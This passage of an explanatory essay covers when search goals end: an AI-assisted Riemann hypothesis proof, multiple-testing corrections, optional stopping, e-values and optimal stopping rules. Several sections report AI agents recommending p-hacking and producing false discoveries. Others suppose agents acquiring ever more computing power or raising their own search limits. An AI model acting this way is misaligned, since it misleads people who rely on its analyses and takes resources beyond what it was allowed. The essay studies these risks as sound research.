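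On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim for a larger family of functions. He published it only as Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a written version runs to about 60,000 pages. Alpöge first gave the figure as more than 250,000, but later said that was a joke.

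Hardly anyone could read the proof, but computers could check it within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks:

- The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
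- The theorem at the end of the code is exactly the statement in Mathlib, which two independent tools confirmed.
- Every step is valid, according to Lean's own checker and several others that different people had written in different programming languages.

Two of the checkers come with a formal proof, which relies on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the four checks match questions the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published eight days before Alpöge's announcement. Rubinstein (2026), at the University of Waterloo, repeated the work separately in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* and found that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

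Checking the proof took fairly little computing time. The technology writer Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines. It also passed all of Rubinstein's checks, and an ordinary 12-core computer can compile it in one to two hours.

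Much less is known about what it took to find the proof. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) notes that Alpöge had not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power he used. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) summarises the timeline in Alpöge's announcement, which runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. The costs of other AI proofs vary too much to be a useful guide. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Binder (2026) estimated an average computing cost of about $110 each for solving nine open problems, but $2.7 million for one outlier, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. He describes all these figures as highly uncertain. Even so, proving the Riemann hypothesis took far less than the solar system's worth of resources used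 in the thought experiment.

A failed search for a proof gives as little evidence about whether a proof exists as a failed search for sevens gives about the rest of pi. Claude had already tried to resolve the hypothesis in the summer of 2026 and, according to Anthropic, failed, although the attempt led to a different new result. Nobody could have told beforehand how close the proof was. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Mowshowitz shows a forecast in which Claude itself gave a 0.05% chance over a 40-day window.

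### Finding a counterexample and settling the question

We now know that the 744-state machine will never halt. Aaronson remarked in 2016 that if anyone proved the hypothesis, a one-state machine that loops forever would represent it just as well. Kun's program would also have run forever if he had kept paying for it and the hardware had lasted.

Whether a search goal can be met can depend on its wording. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, no amount of computing power can meet the goal "Find a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis." The goal "Settle the Riemann hypothesis" could still be met, because a proof would count as well as a counterexample.

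An agent whose only goal is to find a counterexample may not stop when it learns of the proof. If it is certain the proof is correct, every plan has an expected utility of zero and it has no reason to prefer one to another. But if it assigns even a one-in-a-trillion chance to all the checkers sharing some flaw, it still has a reason to seek more computing power, as in the example of the data centre. A designer can avoid this problem by making a proof of non-existence count as success.

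### When neither answer has a proof

Rewarding a disproof as well as a proof doesn't guarantee that the search will end, because some statements have neither in a given system of axioms. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that such statements exist in any consistent system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. In particular, no such system can prove its own consistency.

Most of mathematics rests on the axioms of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF). A Turing machine can go through all the proofs in ZF and halt if it finds one that ends in 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, there is no such proof and the machine runs forever, but ZF cannot prove that it does. The first known machine that ZF cannot prove to run forever, from May 2016, had 7,910 states, and by the end of that month O'Rear had one with 748. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* now lists one with 215 states, which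 Vladimir Reshetnikov found in October 2026. If ZF is consistent and proves no false statements about which machines halt, an agent that had to settle whether this machine halts using only the axioms of ZF would never finish.

Nobody knows whether Goldbach's conjecture is independent of ZF, meaning that ZF can neither prove nor refute it. If it is independent, it must be true, because a false conjecture would have a counterexample, and any reasonable system could refute the conjecture by checking that one number. So if someone proved independence, perhaps with stronger axioms, the proof would also show that no counterexample exists.

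The designer could add this third outcome to the success condition, so that the agent may stop once it has a proof, a disproof or a demonstration that the axioms can't settle the question. Mathematicians accept such an answer for the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the sizes of infinite sets. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms can neither refute nor prove it. But no program can reliably recognise every statement that the axioms leave unsettled. If one could, anyone could use it to solve the halting problem. They would first test whether ZF can prove or disprove that a given machine halts. If it can, they could list proofs until the answer appeared. If it can't, the machine must run forever, since ZF can prove that any halting machine halts by following its steps. An agent can therefore search forever even if its goal accepts all three outcomes.

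## False discoveries and the standard of evidence for success

A run of a thousand sevens in pi would be easy to recognise, but many search goals are vaguer. A company might ask an agent to find a significant pattern in its sales data, or a laboratory might ask for a gene that affects a disease. Random variation also produces patterns, so the success condition for such a goal has to include a standard of evidence for how strong a pattern must be to count. With a loose standard, the agent can make a false discovery, meeting its goal even when there is nothing to find.

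### Twenty tests at the 5% level

Researchers usually express the standard as a p-value. They start from a null hypothesis, the assumption that the effect they are looking for does not exist. The p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if that assumption is true. Researchers in many fields call a result significant when its p-value is 0.05 or less, so a single test of an effect that doesn't exist has a 5% chance of producing a false discovery.

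If an agent runs 20 independent tests at the 5% significance level for effects that don't exist, it has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of at least one false discovery. With 100 tests, the chance is 99.4%. An agent rewarded for any significant result can therefore almost guarantee that reward by running enough tests, whatever the data contain.

The simplest remedy is Bonferroni's correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each result must have a p-value of 0.0025 or less. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the chance of any false find is at most 20 × 0.25% = 5%. This holds even if the tests are related. But the agent will miss many real effects, because it needs much stronger evidence for each one.

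In 1995 Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a less strict method, which controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of announced finds that are not real. The agent sorts its m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank i with a threshold of i × 0.05 / m. It finds the last p-value on the list that is no larger than its threshold, then announces that result and every result before it. The following example has ten tests, so the thresholds rise in steps of 0.005.

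| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Within threshold | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.010 | no | yes |
| 3 | 0.013 | 0.015 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.025 | no | no |
| 6 | 0.210 | 0.030 | no | no |
| 7 | 0.340 | 0.035 | no | no |
| 8 | 0.480 | 0.040 | no | no |
| 9 | 0.710 | 0.045 | no | no |
| 10 | 0.920 | 0.050 | no | no |

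The fourth p-value is the last one within its threshold, so the agent announces four finds. These include the second, although its p-value is slightly above its own threshold. Without correction the agent would have announced five finds, and with Bonferroni's correction only one. If the tests are independent, at most 5% of the announced finds will be false on average.

When none of the effects exist, every announcement is false, so the method limits the chance of making any announcement to 5%. When many effects are real, the standard for each one becomes looser, and an agent could exploit this by adding tests whose outcomes are certain, such as whether ice cream sales rise in hot weather. If it adds 90 of these to its original ten tests, the most promising original result now has rank 91 out of 100 and needs a p-value of only 0.0455 instead of 0.005. The guarantee still holds for the list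 as a whole, but it provides little assurance about the one result of interest.

### The Bible code

Both corrections assume that someone has counted the tests. The dispute over the Bible code shows how hard that can be.

In *Equidistant Letter Sequences in the Book of Genesis*, Witztum, Rips and Rosenberg (1994) looked for words formed by taking letters of the Hebrew text at equal intervals, such as every tenth letter. Almost any word turns up this way in a long text. They claimed that words with related meanings appeared unusually close together, and reported a significance level of 0.00002.

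Their experiment matched 32 famous rabbis, who all lived long after Genesis was written, with their dates of birth or death. Each rabbi had between one and eleven names, titles or nicknames, and the dates came in several spellings. A formula measured how close each name was to each date in the text, and four statistics summarised the overall closeness. To see what chance would produce, Witztum and colleagues randomly reassigned the dates to the rabbis a million times. On their best statistic, only about four in a million of these arrangements did as well as the correct one. Because they had used four statistics, they multiplied this proportion by four, following Bonferroni, which gives the often-quoted figure of 1 in 60,000.

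The journal *Statistical Science* published the result as a "challenging puzzle". Five years later, it published a reply, *Solving the Bible Code Puzzle* (McKay, Bar-Natan and colleagues, 1999), which argued that the multiplication by four covered only a small part of the choices involved. Witztum and colleagues had used far fewer than half of the names these rabbis were known by. They had also chosen which dates to accept, how to spell them and how to measure distance.

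McKay and colleagues showed how much freedom this left. They kept 83 of the original names, deleted 20 and added 29, justifying each change by standards at least as good as those behind the original list. The new names gave a significance level of one in a million in the first 78,064 letters of a Hebrew translation of *War and Peace*, but nothing of interest in Genesis. The original result also depended on very little of the data. Removing the four rabbis who contributed most weakened the significance level from 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 30.

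Witztum objected that the original list followed rules that the *War and Peace* list broke. McKay and colleagues replied that most of these rules first appeared in a letter written nine or ten years after the lists, and that the original list did not follow them consistently.

The *War and Peace* list proves only that the available choices could have produced the result. McKay and colleagues had two other kinds of evidence that they did. First, they tried many small changes to the experiment, such as other date spellings and other ways of measuring distance, and nearly all of them made the result weaker. If Genesis really contained a code, there would be no obvious reason for the original arbitrary choices to have favored the result so consistently. Second, they asked Simcha Emanuel, a specialist in rabbinical history who had not seen the original list, to compile names for the same 32 rabbis.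 The best of the four statistics for his list was 0.233. A list of 26 new rabbis gave 0.404, and an attempt to repeat the whole procedure by the original rules gave 0.254. After they pointed out differences in style between this last list and the original, Emanuel revised it, and the corrected significance level fell to 0.066, still above the usual 0.05.

McKay and colleagues called the process that favoured the result "tuning" and declined to speculate about how it happened. It need not have involved dishonesty. A scholar who believes in the code and has many spellings to choose from could make a series of reasonable decisions that all favour the result. An agent whose only goal is success has a stronger incentive to make such decisions and can try far more combinations.

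### Six nines in pi

Pi has six nines in a row at decimal places 762 to 767. Many people find this striking, because a given six-digit block takes about a million digits to appear on average. The run would have been quite impressive if someone had predicted it. By the formula for runs, the chance of six nines starting within the first 762 places is about 0.07%, or 1 in 1,500.

But nobody predicted the six nines, and other patterns would have been as striking. Allowing for a run of six of any digit raises the chance to about 1 in 150. There are also 1,000 six-digit blocks that repeat a group of three digits, such as 271271, and 1,000 that read the same backwards. The chance that at least one block of either kind starts within the first 762 places is about three in four. If people would have remarked on any of these, the six nines are not much of a surprise.

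Brouwer, by contrast, named the block 0123456789 long before anyone could have found it. So its position, only a little later than average, was a fair test of whether the digits behave like die rolls.

A pattern noticed after the fact can still be worth testing, as long as the test uses new data. Anyone who thinks the six nines show that nines tend to cluster in pi can count runs of nines from place 768 onwards. Razeto and Rossi's counts of seven-digit sequences fit what chance predicts, so the later digits don't support the idea.

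### Patterns that have to exist

*The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (Calude and Longo, 2016) uses Ramsey theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when order becomes unavoidable, to show that every sufficiently large data set must contain regularities, regardless of chance.

In their simplest example, an agent searches strings of zeros and ones for three equal digits at equally spaced positions. The string 01100110 has none, but adding either digit to the end creates one. A 0 puts zeros at positions 1, 5 and 9, and a 1 puts ones at positions 3, 6 and 9. All 512 strings of nine digits contain such a pattern. Van der Waerden's theorem extends this to any number of symbols and any length of pattern, if the string is long enough. Ramsey's theorem does the same for relations between items. For example, any group of six people includes three who have all met each other or three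 who are all strangers.

These theorems hold for every string, including those produced by tossing a coin. Calude and Longo define a correlation as spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database, and argue that most correlations in very large databases are spurious in this sense. They reason that a string with real structure can be compressed into a shorter description, but there are too few short descriptions for most strings to have one. For example, fewer than 1 in 10^82 of all strings of 2,048 binary digits can be shortened by 13.6%, an average reduction for good compression software.

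This proves that an agent whose goal is to find some regularity can always succeed if the data set is large enough. But the guaranteed patterns are quite small. A binary string needs 1,132 digits to guarantee six equal digits at equal spacing, and almost ten million, possibly more, to guarantee twenty. Chance usually produces much longer patterns, of about 15 digits in a random string of 1,132. In practice, most false discoveries come from trying many tests, and Ramsey theory adds little to that danger.

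The claim that most correlations are spurious also depends on counting all possible strings equally. Real databases record prices, temperatures and illnesses, which come from structured processes, so a typical database need not be random even though a typical string is. Calude and Longo's conclusion is easier to defend as a warning that the existence of a pattern is not, by itself, evidence of a cause.

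### Checking until the result is significant

Besides testing many patterns, an agent can produce a false discovery by testing a single pattern repeatedly as data come in. *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (Robbins, 1952) describes an unscrupulous experimenter who wants a statistician to reject a true null hypothesis, and so collects observations one at a time and stops as soon as the result is significant.

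Suppose each observation is a random number with average 0, and the experimenter wants to show that the average is above 0. The sum of n observations is typically about √n away from zero, so the standard test declares significance when the sum exceeds a × √n, where a is 3.09 for a significance level of 0.001. That threshold is sensible for a single n chosen in advance. But the law of the iterated logarithm implies that the sum's largest deviations from zero grow like √(2n ln ln n), which is √n multiplied by a factor, √(2 ln ln n), that eventually exceeds any fixed a. An experimenter who keeps adding observations and retesting is therefore certain to reach significance at some point, however strict the level.

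The wait can be extremely long, since √(2 ln ln n) does not reach 3.09 until n is about 10^51. The experimenter may well reach that threshold sooner, but is certain to reach it only if they can go on indefinitely. At the usual 5% level, the problem appears almost immediately. Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 that checking after every batch of data raises the chance of a false discovery to 14% with five checks, 25% with 20 and 37% with 100. The chance grows more slowly than with independent tests because each check reuses the earlier data.

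Robbins added that nobody has to be trying to deceive anyone, because the experimenter and the statistician "are often the same person". A searching agent that checks its own work is in the same position. Its persistence helps when it looks for sevens but guarantees a false success here.

### Tests that may never stop

Statisticians now have tests that stay valid however often someone checks the data. Many of them use e-values. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines an e-value as a number calculated from the data that is never negative and, if the null hypothesis is true, averages no more than 1. A large e-value is evidence against the null hypothesis.

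An e-value can be understood through betting. Suppose an agent suspects that a machine meant to produce random digits produces too many sevens. The agent starts with one dollar and bets on every digit. If the digit is a seven, the agent's money doubles, and otherwise the agent loses a ninth of it. If one digit in ten is a seven, these bets are fair, because 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the agent can get rich only by luck. The agent's money at any time is then an e-value.

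Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, bounds the chance that the agent wins a large sum by luck. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the agent's money ever reaches 1/α dollars is at most α. For α = 0.05, the agent has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. To see why, suppose the agent stops betting if it reaches 20 dollars, and let p be the chance that this happens. Fair bets cannot raise its expected money above the dollar it began with, and the cases where it reaches 20 dollars contribute at least 20p to that expectation. So 20p is at most 1, and p is at most 5%. The argument holds for any number of bets, so the agent can check its money after every digit for as long as it likes.

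If a fifth of the digits are sevens, the agent's money grows by about 4.5% per digit in the long run and is certain to pass 20 dollars. To be certain of detecting a smaller excess as well, the agent can split its dollar among several bets, each suited to an excess of a different size.

Darling and Robbins had introduced tests with this property in 1967. They replaced the fixed multiple of √n with a boundary that rises fast enough to stay ahead of most random excursions. Shekhar (2025), in *Optimal Anytime-Valid Tests for Composite Nulls*, gives the modern definition. A test of power one at level α satisfies two conditions:

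- If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the test ever stops is at most α.
- If the effect is real, the test stops with probability 1.

The first condition means that when there is no effect, the test runs forever with probability at least 1 − α. *A Best Sequential Test for Symmetry* (Burdick, 1973) uses this property to define tests "of Robbins type".

With the uncorrected 5% test, an agent with a search goal is certain to stop, but if there is nothing to find, it stops with a false discovery. With a power-one test at the 5% level, it has at least a 95% chance of searching forever in that case. Tightening the level to 0.1% raises the chance to at least 99.9%. When there is nothing to find, requiring stronger evidence makes an endless search more likely, because an agent with no other reason to stop can stop only on a false discovery.

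The agent cannot easily tell that it is in the hopeless case either. Shekhar cites a result that any test of this kind needs at least ln(1/α)/D observations on average, where D measures how different the true distribution is from the closest one allowed by the null hypothesis. If a fifth of the machine's digits are sevens, D is about 0.044 and the agent needs at least 67 digits on average at the 5% level. If only 11% are sevens, it needs at least 5,500. A smaller excess would take even longer to detect, so however many digits the agent has checked without a result, there may still be an excess too small to have been detected.

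The designer can solve this by choosing the smallest effect that matters. While the agent bets that there are too many sevens, it can place a second set of bets against the claim that at least 11% of the digits are sevens. If the true share is 10%, an efficient test would reject that claim after roughly 5,700 digits on average. The agent could then report that there is no effect worth finding and stop. This works only for effects that appear throughout the data, not for a single run of sevens somewhere in pi.

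### Spending an error budget

An open-ended search usually tests many hypotheses, and the agent may not know beforehand how many. If it doesn't, it can't use Bonferroni's correction, which needs that number, or the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which needs the full list of p-values. In 2008 Dean Foster and Robert Stine proposed alpha-investing for this situation.

The agent starts with a budget of permitted error, for example 0.0475. Before each test it chooses a significance level a, with a/(1 − a) no larger than the remaining budget. If the test finds nothing, the agent subtracts that amount from the budget. If the test produces a discovery, the budget increases by up to 0.05. These rules control a close relative of the false discovery rate, and if none of the effects exist, the chance of ever announcing one is at most 5%.

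An error budget stops an endless search if every test has to be at the same level, but not if the agent can choose smaller and smaller levels. At a level of 1%, each failure uses about 0.0101 of the budget, so the agent can fail four times. If it instead uses 0.0288 on the first test, a quarter of that on the second, a ninth on the third, and so on, the total never exceeds 0.0475, so the agent can continue forever without a discovery.

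Later tests have to meet very strict significance levels, about 3 in 100 million for the thousandth. But by the lower bound above, the data needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. For an effect of the same size, the thousandth test needs about six times as many observations as a single test at the 5% level, and the millionth needs about ten times as many. So alpha-investing limits false discoveries without limiting the number of tests, and it gives a persistent agent a reason to gather more data for each one. However, an agent can refill its budget by testing things it already knows to be true, much as it could pad the list in the Benjamini–Hochberg method.

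*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) applies a related method, LORD, to AI systems that generate and test scientific hypotheses. LORD sets each test's significance level according to how recently the last discovery came. The paper includes a machine-checked proof that a method in this family controls the false discovery rate. It also warns that AI-written code might accidentally use the validation data during training, which would make the p-values too low in a way no later correction could fix.

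### AI agents that search for significant results

Large language models now do a lot of data analysis, and several groups have measured how often they produce false discoveries. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) reports a test with eleven models. The researchers took data from experiments and removed any effect of the treatment, so that every significant result would be false. Each model had ten rounds to look for a good way to adjust the data, and saw the estimate and p-value each time. It then told a product team whether the effect was significant.

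Depending on the model, 9.6–12.5% of the final reports were false discoveries, about twice the intended 5%. Ten independent tests would have given 40%, but these were ten analyses of the same data, which tend to agree. In a second version, the model had to choose its analysis for each round before seeing that round's data, and the rate was 5.4–7.9%. When the researchers ran the analyses from this second version on the complete data and reported the most significant result, the rate rose to 8.8–12.1%. The lower rate had therefore come from choosing each analysis before seeing the data, not from better analyses.

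*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent in everyday use at a company, where it helped staff run A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to different users. The paper reports that the staff wanted positive results, and that in a number of sessions the agent recommended p-hacking, meaning adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result, for example by removing readings from unfavourable days. Analysts' working hours used to limit how many comparisons anyone could try, but an agent can make each extra one with almost no extra effort. The company now audits completed sessions for p-hacking.

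*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) cites two studies that found autonomous AI scientists frequently p-hacked without human direction. Scientists normally guard against p-hacking by preregistering, or publishing their analysis plan before collecting the data. This doesn't work when the data come from a language model that researchers can already query, because they can try the analysis first and register it later. The proposed solution is to register the analysis for a model that doesn't exist yet.

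Some evidence also suggests that some agents resist pressure to bias their results. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) gave two coding agents a social science question and told them to choose, among defensible analyses, the result closest to a stated hypothesis. In 20 runs of each agent, the share of estimates significantly supporting the hypothesis rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, with overlapping margins of error. For the first agent, the instruction affected the final verdict more than the estimates behind it. These findings seem to conflict with the A/B testing results, but a prompt that openly asks for a biased search may make a model cautious in a way that an ordinary request from a colleague does not.

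Checking the finished report may not be enough to catch a selective search. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers gave agents personas with different prior beliefs, and the agents explored different sets of possible analyses. Many of the resulting reports passed methodological review. Like the published Bible code experiment, such a report can be correct about the analysis it presents but omit the ones the agent tried and dropped. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) notes that a coding agent can run its program to see if it works, while an agent that analyses existing data usually cannot run a new experiment. It warns that such agents could produce publishable claims faster than scientists can verify them.

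*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, the best-developed attempt to build a sound standard of evidence into an agent. The system takes a hypothesis in ordinary language, such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2". One AI agent proposes tests of the hypothesis's implications without seeing the data. A checker discards tests that aren't relevant enough, and a second agent runs the rest and reports a p-value for each. The system converts each p-value into an e-value with the formula e = κ × p^(κ−1), where κ is a constant between 0 and 1, and multiplies the e-values together. If the product reaches 1/α, the system declares the hypothesis validated.

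In the ZAP70 example, the first test found nothing and had a p-value of 1. The published totals fit κ = 0.5, which gives this test an e-value of 0.5. The second test had a p-value of 0.0088, which multiplied the total by 5.3 to give 2.67. The third produced no result and seems to have halved the total again. The fourth had a p-value of 0.00047 and raised the total to 30.78. The search ended there because the experiments used α = 0.1, which sets the threshold at 10.

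To measure false discoveries, Huang and colleagues shuffled the columns of their datasets so that no real relationships remained. On three benchmarks, POPPER validated 8.2–10.3% of the false hypotheses, close to the intended limit of 10%, and 58–64% of the true ones. A version that combined p-values by an older method, which doesn't account for optional stopping, validated 17–31% of the false ones.

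However, the mathematical guarantee assumes that each test follows from the hypothesis and that each p-value is correct, and POPPER relies on language models for both. Without the relevance checker, the error rate rose to as much as 34%. With Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, it reached 78% on one benchmark. Current models are far more capable than those in that study, but *Fisher-R1* (2026) still found that AI agents can make subtle inference errors on well-defined hypothesis tests. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), which applies e-values to the search for unwanted behaviour in AI models, notes that work on AI scientists has not systematically assessed how reliable their findings are.

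POPPER avoids an endless search because its designers limited it to three or five tests, depending on the benchmark. If it reaches the limit without enough evidence, it stops and leaves the hypothesis unvalidated, which doesn't mean that the hypothesis is false. When Huang and colleagues raised the limit, the rate of false discoveries stayed under control and the system validated more of the true hypotheses. An agent that could set its own limit, and whose only goal was to validate its hypothesis, would therefore have a reason to keep raising the limit.

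## When a rational searcher stops

POPPER's search ends because its designers limited the number of tests. An agent that spends its own resources on a search can set its own limit by comparing the value of what another day would use up with the expected gain from that day. If the target might not exist, each day of failure makes success look less likely, and in the simplest case a formula gives the day the agent should stop.

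### The stopping formula

The agent needs four numbers:

- p, the chance at the start that the target exists and is within reach
- λ (lambda), the hazard rate, which is the chance of finding the target in the next day if it exists and the agent hasn't found it yet
- V, the reward for finding it
- c, the cost of a day's search

Suppose that λ stays the same throughout. If the target exists, the chance that the agent still hasn't found it after t days is e^(−λt). With a hazard rate of 1% a day, that is 37% after 100 days and 5% after 300. If the target doesn't exist, the agent is certain to have found nothing. By Bayes' rule, the agent's belief that the target exists, after t days without success, is therefore

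p·e^(−λt) / (p·e^(−λt) + 1 − p).

Another day of search brings an expected gain of this belief times λV, and costs c. The agent should stop when the two are equal, which happens when its belief has fallen to c/(λV). Solving for the time gives

T = (1/λ) × ln[p(λV − c) / ((1 − p)c)].

If pλV is less than c, even the first day isn't worth its cost and the agent never starts.

The belief falls with every failure, so once a day's search isn't worth the resources it uses, no later day's search will be either. In *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, the statistician Thomas Ferguson calls such problems monotone and proves that, under some technical conditions, looking only one step ahead (here, one day) is enough to decide when to stop.

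Suppose an agent thinks the target has a 50% chance of existing (p = 0.5), with λ = 0.01 a day, a reward of $1,000,000 and a cost of $1,000 a day. It should stop when its belief falls to 10%, which takes about 220 days of searching without success. A search of that length has an 89% chance of finding the target if it exists, so the overall chance of success is 44%. On average, the agent searches for 154 days and makes a profit of about $290,000.

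If the reward is ten times larger, the agent continues until its belief falls to 1%, which takes about 460 days. The extra 240 days raise its overall chance of success only from 44% to 49%. Each further tenfold increase in the reward adds about 230 days. Even with a reward a trillion times the original, the agent would stop after a little over eight years.

If searching costs nothing, the agent never stops. It would stop only when its belief reached zero, and the belief approaches zero but never reaches it. The agent that cares only about finding a run of sevens is in this position, so its growing doubt never makes it stop. Even a very small cost changes this. At one cent a day, the agent in the example would stop in less than four years.

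*The Financing of Innovation* (Bergemann and Hege, 2001) shows how belief in the project falls and gives the stopping condition for research that may turn out to be worthless. *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) gives the solved formula for a search that proceeds in separate steps, with the reward set to 1. The formula above is the same result for continuous time, and the dollar examples are calculated from it.

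### Faster searchers and other people's money

Halac and colleagues point out that a more able searcher may stop either later or sooner than a less able one. A higher hazard rate makes each day of searching more valuable, but it also makes each failure stronger evidence that there is nothing to find. In the example, an agent with a hazard rate of 0.2% a day or less never starts. An agent with a rate a little under 0.5% searches longest, for about 280 days. An agent with a rate of 10% stops after 46 days, having searched twice as thoroughly as the original agent and spent a fifth as much.

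The formula also assumes that whoever decides when to stop bears the cost. Bergemann and Hege study an entrepreneur who searches with an investor's money and could divert it to private use. Success ends the funding, so the entrepreneur has a reason to prolong the search. The entrepreneur proposes how to split the reward, and the investor accepts only if their share is expected to cover the cost of the search. The entrepreneur will search honestly only if the remaining share is worth at least as much as the money that could be diverted. Together these conditions in effect double the cost of the search, so funding ends while the belief is still twice the level at which the search should stop. In the example, that would be at 20%, after about 139 days of funded search.

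So in their model the search ends too early, because the investor can anticipate the problem and refuse to pay. If the searcher could spend the investor's money without permission and ignored the investor's losses, its own cost c would be zero.

### When the target certainly exists

If the agent is certain that the target exists, failure can't lower its belief. If the hazard rate is also constant, the agent faces the same decision every day, so it either never starts, because λV is less than c, or continues until it succeeds.

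Ross (1968) proved a more general version of this in *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop*. In his model, an object lies in one of several boxes, and a look in the right box can miss it. For each box, divide the cost of a look by the reward times the chance that a look finds an object that is there. The searcher should never stop before finding the object if these ratios add up to less than 1, and should never start if each ratio is greater than 1. With a single box, one of these conditions must hold unless the ratio is exactly 1, in which case the searcher is indifferent.

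Suppose an agent looks for 20 sevens in a row in pi, knows that pi is normal and treats its digits as die rolls. It needs about 1.1 × 10^20 digits on average. If each digit took as much energy as in StorageReview's record calculation, the electricity would cost about $150 million at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. If that were the only cost, an agent offered a $100 million prize wouldn't start. An agent offered $200 million would keep searching until it found the run, with about a 27% chance of spending more than the prize is worth. Continuing wouldn't be the sunk cost fallacy, because however much the agent had already spent, the expected cost of finishing would still be about $150 million and the prize would still be $200 million.

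Even if the agent initially thinks there is only a 1% chance that no such run exists, the formula implies that it should give up after spending about $520 million.

A similar result holds in a fishing problem that *Optimal Stopping and Applications*, another chapter of Ferguson's text, takes from Norman Starr and Michael Woodroofe. Someone fishes in a lake with a known number of fish, pays for the time and gets a fixed amount for each fish. If the hazard rate for catching each fish never falls, the best time to stop is always just after a catch. A wait without a bite is no reason to leave, because the fish are certainly there and are no harder to catch than before.

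An agent that isn't certain can also go on forever if its own efforts might bring the target into existence. In the model of Kudinova (2023), work on a bad project can turn it into a good one, so the agent's belief may settle at some level instead of falling to the stopping point. In a simplified version, each day of work has a chance η of making a missing target exist. Failure lowers the belief and this chance raises it, and the two effects balance when the belief is η/λ. If ηV is greater than c, the search is still worth its cost at that level, so the agent never stops. With the numbers of the first example, a chance of just over one in a thousand per day would be enough. A firm developing a product may well be in this situation, but someone looking for a run of sevens in pi is not, because work can't change the digits.

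### Searching in several places

According to Iida (1984), Milton Chew was the first to study when to stop a search, and Ross followed. Chew's *Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem* (1973) describes an object that may be in any of several places, one of which nobody can search. The searcher pays for each look and a penalty for giving up before finding the object. Ross showed that a penalty for giving up leads to the same decisions as an equal reward for success.

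In a search for a run of sevens in the digits of pi, the unsearchable place can represent both the possibility that the run is too far out to reach and the possibility that it doesn't exist.

Ross proved that when every place offers the same reward, the searcher should either look where the chance of success per dollar is greatest or stop. Choosing between the two is harder than in the formula, because failure in one place makes the object more likely to be in the others. In his example, there are two boxes, each costing 50 to search, and the reward is 100. The object is in the first box with probability 0.4, and a look there is certain to find it. Otherwise it is in the second, where a look finds it 65% of the time. A first look in either box loses money on average, and so does any plan limited to two looks. But searching the first box and then, if necessary, the second up to twice makes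 an average profit of about 2. A searcher who planned only two looks ahead would wrongly decide not to begin.

In another of Ross's examples, an agent does better by first looking where it can earn nothing. An object is in box 1 with probability 3/4 and in box 2 with probability 1/4. Finding it earns nothing in box 1 and 210 in box 2. Looking in box 1 costs 5, looking in box 2 costs 10, and a look always finds the object if it is there. Going straight to box 2 has an expected profit of 42.5. Looking in box 1 first raises this to 45, because three times in four the agent finds the object there and avoids the cost of looking in box 2.

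Box 2 could stand for a counterexample to a conjecture, and box 1 for a proof that no counterexample exists. If searching costs money, an agent that wants only the counterexample may still find it worthwhile to look for the proof, because finding it would keep the agent from spending more on a hopeless search. If searching is free, the agent doesn't have this reason to look for the proof.

Free searches can even leave an agent without a best plan. In Ross's example, an object worth 10 is in one of two boxes. With probability 1/10 it is in the first, which is free to search, but each look has an even chance of missing it. Otherwise it is in the second, which costs 1 to search and where a look never misses. Before paying to search the second box, another free look in the first is always worthwhile, since it might save the fee. The longer the agent puts off paying, the closer its expected profit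 gets to 9.1. But if it never opens the second box, its expected profit is only 1.

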